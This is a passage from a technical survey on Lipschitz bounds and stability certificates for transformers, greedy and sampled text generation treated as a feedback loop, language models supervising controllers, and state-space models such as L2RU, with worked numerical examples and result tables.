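whatever the depth. For κ = 1 and 24 branches, the left side is 2.7 instead of 17 million.

The bound (1 + κ/S)^S is loose if κ is loose. LipsFormer's bound for cosine attention contains 1/√ε, so it is above 1,000 when ε = 10⁻⁶ and the weight matrices have norm 1. With κ = 1,000 and S = 24 branches, (1 + κ/S)^S is about 10³⁹. The simpler bound e^κ is about 10⁴³⁴ here, because it is close to (1 + κ/S)^S only if κ is much smaller than S.

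The small LipsFormer model has 25 blocks with three branches each, so the e^κ rule requires α = 1/75, or about 0.013. Qi and colleagues started α at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and reached accuracies of 81.4%, 81.6% and 81.3%, while training diverged at 0.4. Small branches clearly help training, but the rule covers none of these runs. With α = 0.2 and κ = 1, the product over the 75 branches is about 870,000.

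Pethick averages the branch and the identity instead of adding them:

(1 − α)x + αf(x), with constant at most 1 − α + αL.

If L ≤ 1, this product is at most 1, so a network of any depth has Lipschitz bound 1. With α = 1/S and branch constants of at most κ, where κ ≥ 1, the product is at most e^(κ−1), which is smaller than the bound from LipsFormer's rule by a factor of e. However, each branch shrinks the input's direct contribution. After 24 branches, its weight is (1 − α)²⁴, which is 36% for α = 1/24 and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for α = 1/2.

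Some transformers compute attention and the gated unit in parallel from the same input x. Adding both outputs to x gives the bound 1 + L_A + L_M. If both constants are 1, this is 3, compared with 4 when the layers are applied in sequence. Pethick's parallel version drops the identity and takes a weighted average of the two branches, so its bound is (1 − α)L_A + αL_M.

### Training under an enforced bound

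In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how well a transformer predicts text when its Lipschitz bound is enforced throughout training. They started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a given loss as fast as possible, and trained a 145-million-parameter model on internet text.

They removed all normalization layers and replaced residual addition with averaging, with α equal to 1 divided by the number of branches. They divided the GeLU activation by its maximum slope, 1.1289, and the query-key products by d_k instead of √d_k, because two aligned vectors with root-mean-square size (RMS) 1 have inner product d_k. With that scaling, attention keeps its Lipschitz bound of 1 as long as queries, keys and values have RMS at most 1. A factor of 1/3 compensates for the token entering three times, as query,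 key and value.

After every training step, they limit each weight matrix's norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can increase a vector's RMS, to σ. The optimizer Muon suits such limits because each of its steps changes a matrix by at most the learning rate η in spectral norm. With weight decay λ, a matrix of norm w has norm at most w(1 − λη) + η after the step, so the norm cannot grow beyond 1/λ. In 2,400 smaller training runs, Muon reached both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than the more common AdamW.

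To bound the whole model, Newhouse and colleagues go through the layers twice. The first pass bounds the RMS of the token vectors at each layer, starting from an RMS of at most 1. The second pass multiplies the constants of the averaged layers, using the bounds from the first pass to calculate each attention constant. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of tokens the model predicts correctly, and the last column gives the largest entry of any activation vector over one batch of 393,000 tokens.

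| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Validation loss | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| σ = 8, normalizing the matrices | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 3.58 | 103 |
| σ = 8, capping the large singular values | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| σ = 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |
| LipsFormer design | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.13 | 61 |

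The model with σ = 16 needed 2.8 billion training tokens to match the baseline, and the others used 0.7 billion. Without a limit on the weights, the same architecture diverged. For the LipsFormer row, Newhouse and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁶. They point out that the official LipsFormer code sets it to zero, which may rule out any finite bound.

With σ = 1, no token vector can exceed RMS 1, so every attention constant stays at 1 and the bound does not grow with depth. Most of the bound of 10 comes from multiplying the final scores by 8. With σ = 16, the bound on token size grows with depth. In a model with 12 blocks where every matrix has norm 16, the averaged attention layer can enlarge a token 11.6-fold and the next layer 10.4-fold in each block, so the bound allows an RMS of about 10²⁵ after the last block. The largest entry in the test batch was 160, and a vector's RMS never exceeds its largest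 entry, so the RMS on this batch was at least 22 orders of magnitude below the bound. Other texts could give larger values.

The Lipschitz bound depends on the square of these sizes, because the attention constant contains the product of the value size and the query or key size. If the size bound grows by a fixed factor per block, the exponent of the final bound grows with the square of the depth. A normalization layer with slope at most 1, such as Pethick's, would stop this growth, because every branch would then receive tokens with RMS at most 1. By the same rules, 12 blocks with σ = 16 would still give a bound above 10⁵⁰. A bound near 1 requires small weights in every branch, as in Pethick's limit for SwiGLU units.

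Even the bound of 10 guarantees little about the model's prediction. The model outputs a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the bound limits the RMS of the score changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a change with RMS r can alter the gap between two scores by up to √(2 · 50,000)·r, or about 316r. If the two highest scores are 1 apart, the bound guarantees an unchanged prediction only for changes to the token vectors with RMS up to 0.0003.

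The paper's bound for the second half of a block is also slightly too small, because it divides by 1.1289 even though the scaled GeLU already has slope at most 1. Correcting this raises the bound of 10 by about 6% with 12 blocks, and multiplies the bound of 10²⁶⁴ by at most 4.3.

Small bounds are easier to achieve in shallow models. A three-layer model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's works, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger reference model that was trained with a different optimizer and may not have been well tuned.

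### One matrix inequality per layer

A product of Lipschitz constants ignores direction, so it misses cancellations between layers. If f(x) = −x, then x + f(x) is always zero, but the rule for residual connections gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. An LMI can account for such cancellations. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a ReLU network with three layers of width 100 that recognizes handwritten digits. The product of the layer norms is 26.78, and a semidefinite method gives a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds.

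More than half of that gain is possible without an LMI. Dividing the input of a ReLU neuron by a positive number and multiplying its output by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the norms of the weight matrices. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling and reduced the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, replace the single large LMI of LipSDP with one small LMI per layer. They treat the network as a system in which the layer number plays the role of time. Let δₖ be the difference between two runs after layer k. The solver chooses symmetric matrices X₀, …, X_l with X₀ = ρI and X_l = I such that at every layer

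δₖᵀXₖδₖ ≤ δₖ₋₁ᵀXₖ₋₁δₖ₋₁.

Chaining these inequalities gives ‖δ_l‖² ≤ ρ‖δ₀‖², so √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. The matrix Xₖ gives more weight to directions that later layers amplify. For a layer φ(Wx + b) with slopes in [0, 1], the inequality holds if some diagonal matrix T with positive entries satisfies

[Xₖ₋₁, −WᵀT; −TW, 2T − Xₖ] ⪰ 0,

where "⪰ 0" means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The proof works in the same way as the one for LipSDP.

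Pauli and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, the best bound from this splitting equals LipSDP's. In their tests, the layer-wise version was slower than LipSDP up to 8 layers and faster beyond that. Splitting the network into groups of several layers was faster still. For a network with 32 layers of 64 neurons, the best choice was four groups of eight layers.

For a residual layer x + W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the condition is

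[Xₖ₋₁ − Xₖ, −W₁ᵀT − XₖW₂; −TW₁ − W₂ᵀXₖ, 2T − W₂ᵀXₖW₂] ⪰ 0.

The scalar layer x − tanh(x) has W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1. Setting both X matrices and T to 1 turns the condition into [0, 0; 0, 1] ⪰ 0, which is true, so the layer has Lipschitz bound 1. A stack of 24 such layers also has bound 1, while the product rule gives 17 million. For x + tanh(x), the slope at zero is 2, so an LMI cannot improve on the product rule. On an 18-layer residual network with fully connected layers, the semidefinite bound was very close to a lower bound that Pauli and colleagues found by testing inputs.

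An LMI on differences also leaves out the offsets b, which determine whether neurons are steep at the same input, so its bound must hold for the worst offsets in every layer. Kuang and colleagues construct ReLU and tanh layers with d neurons in which changing only the offsets moves the true constant between 0 and a multiple of d.

### Fitting a transformer block into the LMIs

Pauli and colleagues cover layer types including convolutions, pooling and state-space layers, but not attention, softmax or normalization. Constraints for the last three also exist, and the table lists what each part of a block could contribute to an LMI on differences.

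| Part | Constraint | Free weights | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matrices, residual addition | exact equation | not needed | none |
| RMSNorm without gains | co-coercive with factor √ε | one per token | ε > 0 |
| Query-key scores | product with bounded factors | three per score | bounded queries and keys |
| Softmax | co-coercive, changes sum to zero | one per row, plus two free vectors | none |
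| Attention weights times values | product with bounded factors | three per product | bounded values |
| Activation in the gated unit | slope interval | one per neuron | none |
| Gate times value | product with bounded factors | three per neuron | bounded inputs |

In a pre-norm transformer with positive ε, normalization provides all the bounds in the last column, so the constraints hold for every input. It is less clear whether the resulting bound would be smaller than a product of constants.

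Normalization removes most of the benefit of the matrices Xₖ. Its constraint has a single weight λ per token, so the condition for a normalization layer with input matrix X₋ and output matrix X is

[X₋, −λI; −λI, 2λ√ε·I − X] ⪰ 0.

Let x be the largest eigenvalue of X. The lower right block requires λ ≥ x/(2√ε). Even in a direction to which X gives no weight, X₋ must be at least λ/(2√ε) ≥ x/(4ε). Ignoring direction would give x/ε. Knowing which directions matter to the later layers therefore lowers X₋ by at most a factor of 4, which improves the length bound at a normalization layer by at most a factor of 2.

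Quadratic forms also suit attention poorly. Suppose that 12 causally masked attention layers only average their tokens, with unknown attention weights that are the same in both runs and no residual connections. The last output is then an average of the input tokens, so its true Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Let Xₖ have one weight μᵢ per token. Because all tokens from position j onward may attend to token j, its weight before a layer must be at least the sum of the weights μᵢ with i ≥ j after that layer. For 1,024 tokens, starting from a weight of 1 on the last token and taking these sums 12 times gives the first token a weight of about 3 × 10²⁵. The Lipschitz bound is the square root of this weight, about 6 × 10¹². The largest-token norm gives a bound of exactly 1.

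Some of the steepness comes from the network itself, so no certificate can remove it. With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so the attention half of a block maps its vector x₁ to x₁ + W_O W_V N(x₁), where N is RMSNorm. At x₁ = 0 the slope is I + W_O W_V/√ε. If W_O W_V has norm 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶, this slope has norm at least 999. Proving a smaller bound requires showing that the first token's vector stays away from zero.

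The LMIs would also be very large. In GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens with 768 coordinates each make 786,432 variables per layer. A general symmetric matrix Xₖ of that size has about 3 × 10¹¹ distinct entries, which take up 2.5 terabytes in double precision. Even with a causal mask, the attention half also has 6.3 million scores and as many weights. An LMI that includes them has about 15 million rows and 10¹⁴ distinct entries. By comparison, Ataei's largest program for a single head had 2,510 rows.

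Using the same 768×768 matrix for every token would reduce Xₖ to 295,296 unknowns. Pauli and colleagues share one matrix across the pixels of an image in the same way, and they list this sharing as one source of looseness. In a transformer it would also bring back the factor √n, because such a matrix treats all tokens equally. It would be more practical to combine the largest-token norm for attention with an LMI for the second half of each block, which processes one token at a time. In GPT-2 small that half has 3,072 hidden neurons, about as many as the single hidden layer for which LipSDP needed 12 minutes.

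### Certified accuracy of transformers

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they conclude that Lipschitz-bounded transformers are better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. The certificates for small vision transformers and text classifiers are consistent with this conclusion, since both LoFAST and GaLileo certified much less as the number of layers grew.

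For comparison, Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which a 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24. Perturbing the same image by about 0.07 changes an ordinary ResNet-56's prediction.

Brau and colleagues describe LipNeXt, a recent design that mixes information between image positions without attention. Each layer applies an orthogonal matrix R to the features, shifts some of them to neighbouring positions and applies Rᵀ. A shift only permutes entries, so the layer is exactly 1-Lipschitz. Unlike attention, the layer mixes positions in the same way for every input, so its Lipschitz constant does not depend on the size of the tokens.

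A computed bound can also be wrong for numerical reasons. Programs often estimate the spectral norm of a matrix by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz bound that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Underestimating each norm by 1% reduces the product of 50 norms to 61% of its true value. Gram iteration, which works on the matrix itself, approaches the norm from above, so the certificate stays valid.

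## Text generation as a feedback loop

A Lipschitz bound for a whole transformer covers one pass through the network, from a context to the scores for the next token. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token using the scores, appends it to the context and runs the network again, so each output becomes part of later inputs. This feedback loop fits the standard IQC form, in which a linear part is connected to one component that is hard to analyze.

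### The window as a shift register

The linear part stores the context. Suppose that the context has room for n tokens and that each token has an embedding, the vector of d coordinates that represents it at the network's input. The state xₖ stacks the embeddings of the last n tokens, oldest first, and

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Bwₖ, wₖ = Δ(xₖ).

For n = 3, A = [0, I, 0; 0, 0, I; 0, 0, 0] and B = [0; 0; I]. Multiplying by A drops the oldest embedding and moves the others up one place, and adding Bwₖ puts the new embedding wₖ in the last place. Engineers call this kind of memory a shift register. The component Δ runs the transformer on the window, chooses a token and looks up its embedding. The prompt sets the initial state. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses the same shift for n-gram models, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones.

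Because Aⁿ = 0, a difference between two prompts leaves the shift register's window after n steps, and only Δ can reintroduce one. Each embedding stays in the window for n steps, so the register's gain from w to x is exactly √n in the Euclidean norm, or 1 if we measure the largest change to any one token. Two runs therefore converge if Δ has a Lipschitz constant below 1/√n in the Euclidean norm, which is 1/32 for 1,024 tokens, or below 1 in the largest-token norm. The second condition is easier to meet, since the first implies it.

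The state grows until the window is full. We can keep its dimension fixed by filling the unused places with a padding vector that the network masks out. But no token leaves the window during this phase, so two runs with different prompts cannot converge until the window is full, and they never converge if the program stops there.

### What the stability theorem requires

Megretski and Rantzer's theorem requires the linear part to be stable and the component Δ to have finite gain. When Δ is multiplied by any factor between 0 and 1, the loop must still have exactly one response to each input, and the scaled Δ must satisfy the IQC. The solver then searches for a multiplier that makes a matrix inequality hold at every frequency.

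The shift register is stable, and the loop has exactly one response because each new token depends only on earlier ones. However, Δ has no finite gain relative to zero, because the chosen embedding keeps its length even as the embeddings in the window shrink toward zero. The generated embeddings also do not decay to zero, so they form a signal of infinite energy, while the theorem covers signals of finite energy. Comparing two runs avoids both problems, but the incremental theorem requires Δ to have a finite incremental gain.

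### Ties between tokens

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Suppose tokens a and b tie for the highest score at a window x. Moving x by a distance t in one direction makes decoding pick a, and moving it by t in the opposite direction makes it pick b. The two windows are 2t apart, but the outputs differ by ‖e_a − e_b‖, the distance between the two embeddings, however small t is. With embeddings 1 apart and t = 10⁻⁶, the output difference is 500,000 times the input difference. This ratio grows without bound as t shrinks, so greedy decoding has no finite incremental gain. A smaller Lipschitz bound on the transformer would not remove the jump, which comes from choosing the token. Sampling with a fixed random seed has similar jumps.

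Two different windows of real tokens cannot be arbitrarily close to each other. If m is the smallest and D the largest distance between the embeddings of two different tokens, then greedy decoding has an incremental gain of at most D/m on these windows, measured in the largest-token norm. This bound is finite but never below 1, so it is not enough to prove convergence.

Even if the window does not change, rounding errors can change the scores enough to break a tie differently. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 greedy completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" by the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model included 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because the server's load varied. The load determines how many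 requests the server processes together, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. Making the order independent of the load produced 1,000 identical texts. In a separate speed test, the fixed order took 42 seconds instead of 26.

These early differences can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the hardware or batch size altered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and its response length by 9,000 tokens.

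Small enough changes in the scores do not affect greedy decoding unless the top scores are tied. The chosen token stays the same if its score leads the next highest by more than twice the largest change in any score. As long as this holds at every step, two runs generate the same tokens, and the loop adds nothing to the difference between their prompts. One can check this condition step by step for a particular text without a stability theorem. The guarantee ends at the first step where the lead is too small.

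### What convergence would mean for text

Suppose we could prove that any two greedy runs with a sliding window converge to each other. Shifting a run by one token gives another run, so the windows xₖ₊₁ and xₖ also converge to each other. Different windows are at least m apart, so xₖ₊₁ and xₖ must be equal from some step on. The model then repeats one token forever, the same one for every prompt. If that token marks the end of the text, every text ends. Otherwise, the model always gets stuck repeating it.

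*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) constructs a loop whose runs all converge to each other but never settle at a fixed point. The loop contains a component that changes over time, which greedy decoding lacks when the weights are fixed and the sliding window is full.

Boundedness is just as uninformative for text generation. If every embedding has norm at most R, the state has norm at most √n·R, even in an untrained model. Greedy decoding with a sliding window always ends in a cycle, because there are finitely many possible windows. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,024, there are about 10⁴⁸¹² of them, so the cycle may not start within any practical time.

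### Probabilities instead of tokens

The probabilities from which a program samples the next token change continuously with the scores. Total variation, the usual distance between two distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in the individual probabilities. By Ataei's range bound for softmax, it is at most

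r/(4T),

where T is the sampling temperature and r is the largest score change minus the smallest. If every score changes by at most 0.1, the total variation is at most 0.05 at T = 1 and 0.5 at T = 0.1. The bound grows without limit as T approaches zero, where sampling becomes greedy decoding.

If the two distributions are at distance v, two samplers can share random numbers so that they pick the same token with probability 1 − v. With v = 0.001 at every step, they agree on 100 tokens with probability at least 90%. With v = 0.05, this guarantee drops to 0.6%.

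Many programs sample only from the most likely tokens, which reintroduces the jumps. Suppose a program keeps the top two tokens and the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A tiny change in the probabilities can switch which of the last two tokens it keeps, and the sampling distribution then jumps by 3/7 in total variation.

To follow the probabilities over many steps, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat each possible context as a state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The chain passes through the shorter contexts once and then stays among the full windows. If every token always has a positive probability, the distribution over windows converges to one limit for every prompt. After k steps, each probability is within

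(1 − 2ε)^(⌊k/n⌋ − 1)

of its limit, where ε is the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in n steps.

One experiment used a small model trained on sequences of 0s and 1s with a window of three tokens, which gives 14 contexts. The model took about 300 steps to reach the limit at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2 it had not reached the limit after a million steps.

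The bound is practically useless for language models. The probabilities of all full windows sum to 1, so ε is at most 10⁻⁴⁸¹² for the vocabulary and window above. Zekri and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁶, far above any possible value, in a plot that includes three large language models. The limit may also be trivial. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that if generation stops at an end-of-text token, the chain can never leave that state. If every text eventually ends, the limit puts all its probability on finished text.

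A sharper condition uses the influence of each earlier token. Let cⱼ be the largest total variation that results from changing only the token j places back. If two windows differ in several places, changing one token at a time shows that their next-token distributions differ by at most the sum of the corresponding cⱼ. Let uₖ be the probability that two runs choose different tokens at step k. With shared random numbers,

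uₖ ≤ c₁uₖ₋₁ + … + cₙuₖ₋ₙ.

If the cⱼ sum to less than 1, uₖ goes to zero, so the prompt's influence on later tokens fades to zero. This condition is the probabilistic version of a Lipschitz constant below 1 in the largest-token norm. It fails for models that follow instructions, because adding or removing one word such as "not" can reverse an answer, which makes a single cⱼ nearly 1.

### Inserted and deleted words

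All these measures compare two windows position by position. Inserting one word at the beginning of a text moves every later token by one position, so almost every position in the window changes even though the texts are nearly the same.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, use a notion of robustness that allows for such edits. The user lists permitted edits and how often each may occur, for example deleting "to" or "the" once and replacing "movie" with "film" once. A text classifier is robust on a text if it gives the same label to every version that these edits can produce. To certify this, they compute attention one key at a time. For a fixed query with scores sᵢ and values vᵢ,

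fᵢ = vᵢσ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) + fᵢ₋₁σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ), gᵢ = log(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ)),

where σ is the logistic sigmoid, f₁ = v₁ and g₁ = s₁. Here g is the log-sum-exp of the scores so far and f is the attention output so far. A verifier for recurrent networks can process these steps while keeping track of the possible edits. Because an edit can move a word to another position, the method stores the vector for each word separately from the vector for its position.

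The method applies to models with one attention layer that output a single label. The recurrence runs over the keys for one fixed query, so a text generator would have to restart it for every new token.

### Continuous outputs

The discontinuity disappears if the network outputs numbers that the loop uses directly, such as forces or predicted temperatures. *Stability of discrete-time feed-forward neural networks in NARX configuration* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) studies networks that predict a physical system's next output from a window of past inputs and outputs. These models have the same shift register as text generation. The paper gives an inequality on the weights that guarantees incremental input-to-state stability (δISS), meaning that the distance between two runs is at most a decaying term that starts from their initial distance, plus a term that depends on the largest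 difference between their inputs. Training can enforce the inequality, and the paper tests the method on a simulated chemical process. Convergence to a single point does not imply δISS, as *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) notes. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) rewrites the same models as recurrent networks whose state contains the window.

Marino and colleagues prove δISS for a transformer in their flight controller. The transformer reads the last 11 measurements and sets the costs that an optimizer minimizes when it chooses the next action. They model it as

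zₖ₊₁ = α₂yₖ + f(yₖ), yₖ = g(α₁zₖ + Att(zₖ, pₖ)),

where pₖ is the embedded measurement history, g is LayerNorm, f is a small network and Att is attention with queries from z and keys and values from p. They call z a virtual state because a transformer has no recurrent memory of its own. The residual weights α₁ and α₂ are below 1. Two runs converge if their inputs agree and

(α₂ + F)·G·(α₁ + M) < 1,

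where F, G and M are Lipschitz bounds for f, g and attention as a function of z. The norm is the largest sum of absolute entries in any token.

This condition is strict. For tokens with 128 coordinates and LayerNorm gains of 1, their formula gives G = 6.3 with the stabilizer ε = 0.1 that they use in the stability penalty. For two heads and weight matrices of norm 1, M is 1.4, so α₂ + F has to be below 0.12 even if α₁ is close to zero. With a more usual ε of 10⁻⁵, G would be 627.

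The formula for G also gives too small a value, because it uses LayerNorm's slope at equal coordinates, which is not the steepest slope in this norm or in the sup-norm. For 128 coordinates, the slope can reach 2.50/√ε, while the formula gives 1.98/√ε. A valid proof therefore needs the left side of the condition to be below 0.79, and possibly lower. M, however, is larger than necessary because it grows in proportion to the number of measurements. Ataei's range bound would remove this factor and reduce M from 1.4 to 0.25 in this example.

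For the whole loop, Marino and colleagues need a second condition,

(1 − ρ)(1 − A) > γ,

where ρ is the factor by which the controlled vehicle contracts differences at each step, A is the left side of the transformer condition and γ is the product of the gains between vehicle and transformer. If ρ = 0.9 and A = 0.5, γ has to be below 0.05. Two runs then approach each other up to a distance that depends on the disturbances. The proof assumes bounded states and actions, smooth vehicle dynamics, a sufficiently curved cost function and an operating region where no constraint is active.

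Training only encourages this condition through a penalty, so it may not hold after training. The table gives results under sensor noise and disturbances. The target error is a quadrotor's final distance from its goal over 10 runs, and the collision rate is for four robots swapping positions.

| Controller | Target error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without history | diverged in all 10 runs | 50.0% |
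| Transformer without penalty | 0.85 m | 37.5% |
| Transformer, first condition in the penalty | 0.22 m | 33.3% |
| Transformer, second condition in the penalty | 0.15 m | 0% |

Penalizing the second condition clearly helped more than penalizing the first alone. However, the collision test had only 15 runs, and zero collisions in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence. The rates of 50% and 37.5% also do not correspond to whole numbers of collisions in 15 runs. The penalty increased the quadrotor's heading error in free space from 0.25 to 0.60 radians.

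*Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) instead adjusts the weights of all transformer layers while the controller runs, using an update rule derived from a stability analysis. The controller aims to make the system follow a desired trajectory, which is different from making any two runs converge to each other.

### Semidefinite programs for networks in a loop

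Wang and colleagues certify loops that contain a linear system, a feed-forward network and an uncertain component described by incremental IQCs. Their full LMI includes the slope restriction of every neuron, so it grows with the depth of the network. To avoid this, they split it into two LMIs linked by matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The network's LMI proves that

[δ; w]ᵀ [Y₁, Y₃; Y₃ᵀ, Y₂] [δ; w] ≤ 0

for any change δ in the network's input and the resulting change w in its output. The other LMI needs only this inequality. Choosing Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L and Y₃ = 0 gives the Lipschitz bound √L, so the usual small-gain test is a special case. The method alternates between improving the Y matrices and recomputing the network's certificate with a fast Lipschitz method.

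The table gives certified bounds on the ratio of output change to disturbance change, where the size of a change is the square root of its total energy over time. Each entry is the best bound from the Lipschitz methods that finished.

| Loop | Full LMI | Split LMI | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 state, 20 layers of 50 neurons | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| 1 state, 100 layers | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
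| 1 state, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| 5 states, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking, 4 states, two layers of 256 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

The split loses little accuracy and handles 250,000 neurons on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. But the networks have only elementwise activations with slopes in [0, 1], and no attention or normalization. A transformer with continuous outputs could be handled with a Lipschitz bound, which gives the small-gain version. The size of the remaining LMI does not depend on the network's depth, but it still grows with the state dimension. The tested loops have at most five state variables, whereas the text window of GPT-2 small has 786,432 state variables.

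### Language models above a controller

Language models also take part in control loops, where their text sets goals or parameters for a physical system. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey this work and recommend that the model act as a slow supervisor above a fast controller with its own stability proof. They treat slow responses as delays, failed calls as lost messages and the finite set of possible outputs as quantization, the rounding of signals to a limited set of values. They model a wrong but plausible output as a disturbance δ added to the ideal parameters, with

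P(‖δ‖ > b) ≤ β(b)

for some function β. If the fast controller is input-to-state stable and its action depends on the parameters in a Lipschitz way, the state stays within a range that grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", since each application has to prove the assumptions.

This approach avoids the discontinuity, because a jump between two tokens becomes a disturbance of limited size. Errors are always bounded when the outputs come from a finite set, but the bound may be as wide as the set itself. A useful guarantee needs a small b with a small β(b), and the model's architecture doesn't ensure this. The errors can also depend on the state of the loop. A bad parameter can move the system into an unfamiliar situation where the model makes more mistakes, so β has to hold in every situation the loop can reach.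 Even rare errors recur over many calls. With one call every 10 seconds and a 0.1% chance of a large error per call, about nine large errors would occur per day.

Du and Chan find that guarantees are strongest when the model only helps design a controller that engineers verify before use, and weakest when it chooses actions directly. They identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

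## State-space and recurrent models with built-in bounds

A state-space model (SSM) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state of fixed size forward. In the simplest kind, each layer is a linear recurrence followed by an elementwise function φ:

hₖ₊₁ = Ahₖ + Bdₖ, zₖ = Chₖ + Ddₖ, yₖ = φ(zₖ),

where d is the layer's input, h its state and y its output. The matrices are the same at every step and for every input, so the layer never multiplies two signals. A slope restriction covers φ, which is the only nonlinear part, and the linear part has an exact test.

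### The bounded real lemma

The gain of the linear part is the largest ratio of output size to input size when the state starts at zero. Size is again the square root of total energy. The gain is also the Lipschitz constant because, in a linear system, the difference between two inputs produces the difference between their outputs.

By the bounded real lemma, the state decays and the gain is below γ exactly when some matrix P with only positive eigenvalues satisfies

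[AᵀPA − P + CᵀC, AᵀPB + CᵀD; BᵀPA + DᵀC, BᵀPB + DᵀD − γ²I] ≺ 0,

where "≺ 0" means that all eigenvalues are negative. Multiplying this matrix from both sides by the vector that stacks hₖ and dₖ gives

hₖ₊₁ᵀPhₖ₊₁ − hₖᵀPhₖ + ‖zₖ‖² − γ²‖dₖ‖² ≤ 0.

The term hᵀPh acts as energy stored in the state. When we add the inequalities over all steps, the stored energies cancel in pairs, which leaves Σ‖zₖ‖² ≤ γ²Σ‖dₖ‖².

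For example, take hₖ₊₁ = 0.9hₖ + dₖ with output zₖ = hₖ. With P = 10 and γ = 10, the left side of the inequality equals −0.9(h − 10d)², which is never positive, so the gain is at most 10. A long constant input of 1 drives the state toward 10, so no smaller bound holds.

To include φ, we add its slope restriction to the same LMI, as in LipSDP. The combined test is then no longer exact.

### L2RU

Keeping an LMI satisfied throughout training normally requires a projection or a penalty at every step. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) avoids this with a free parametrization, a formula that turns almost any list of real numbers into matrices A, B, C and D that satisfy the bounded real lemma for a chosen γ. Gradient descent can then adjust the numbers without constraints, and the bound holds before training and after every step.

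They give two such formulas. One covers almost every system with gain below γ whose state, input and output have the same dimension. Its matrix A is dense, so a program has to compute the states one after another. The other formula makes A diagonal, with complex entries

λⱼ = exp(−exp(μⱼ) + i·exp(θⱼ)).

For any real μⱼ, |λⱼ| < 1, so the state decays. The formula also fixes a diagonal P and divides B and C by a common number large enough for the LMI to hold. With a diagonal A, a parallel algorithm can process T steps in about log T rounds.

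Requiring P to be diagonal makes some certificates loose. For example, suppose two states are both multiplied by 0.9 at each step and receive the same input, and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, and any positive bound can be proved with a general P, but a diagonal P cannot be used to prove a bound below 10.5.

The full model stacks several layers between a linear encoder and a linear decoder. Each layer has a residual connection, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + γᵢζᵢ, where γᵢ is the gain of the linear part and ζᵢ is the Lipschitz bound of the nonlinear function. The formula multiplies the decoder by the desired total bound and divides it by the product of the layer bounds and by the norms of the encoder and decoder. If every γᵢζᵢ = 1, three layers shrink the decoder 8-fold, but training can lessen this by reducing γᵢ and ζᵢ, which are free parameters.

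The dense formula needs the spectral norm of a matrix at every step. Massai and colleagues suggest that power iteration could approximate this norm without losing the bound. However, the bound is no longer guaranteed if power iteration stops early and underestimates the norm. They also suggest using the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm.

In a first test, Massai and colleagues trained only the linear parts to imitate a random eight-state system with a gain of 3, using gain bounds from 1 to 12. The dense version had a much smaller error than the diagonal version at every bound, and its gain reached the true value once the bound was somewhat looser than 3. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even at the loosest bounds, which is consistent with the two-state example.

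They then trained complete three-layer models on Cascaded Tanks, a benchmark with one training recording and one test recording of water levels in two connected tanks.

| | Dense A | Diagonal A |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,358 | 1,385 |
| Test error (root mean square) | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 0.430 ± 0.140 |
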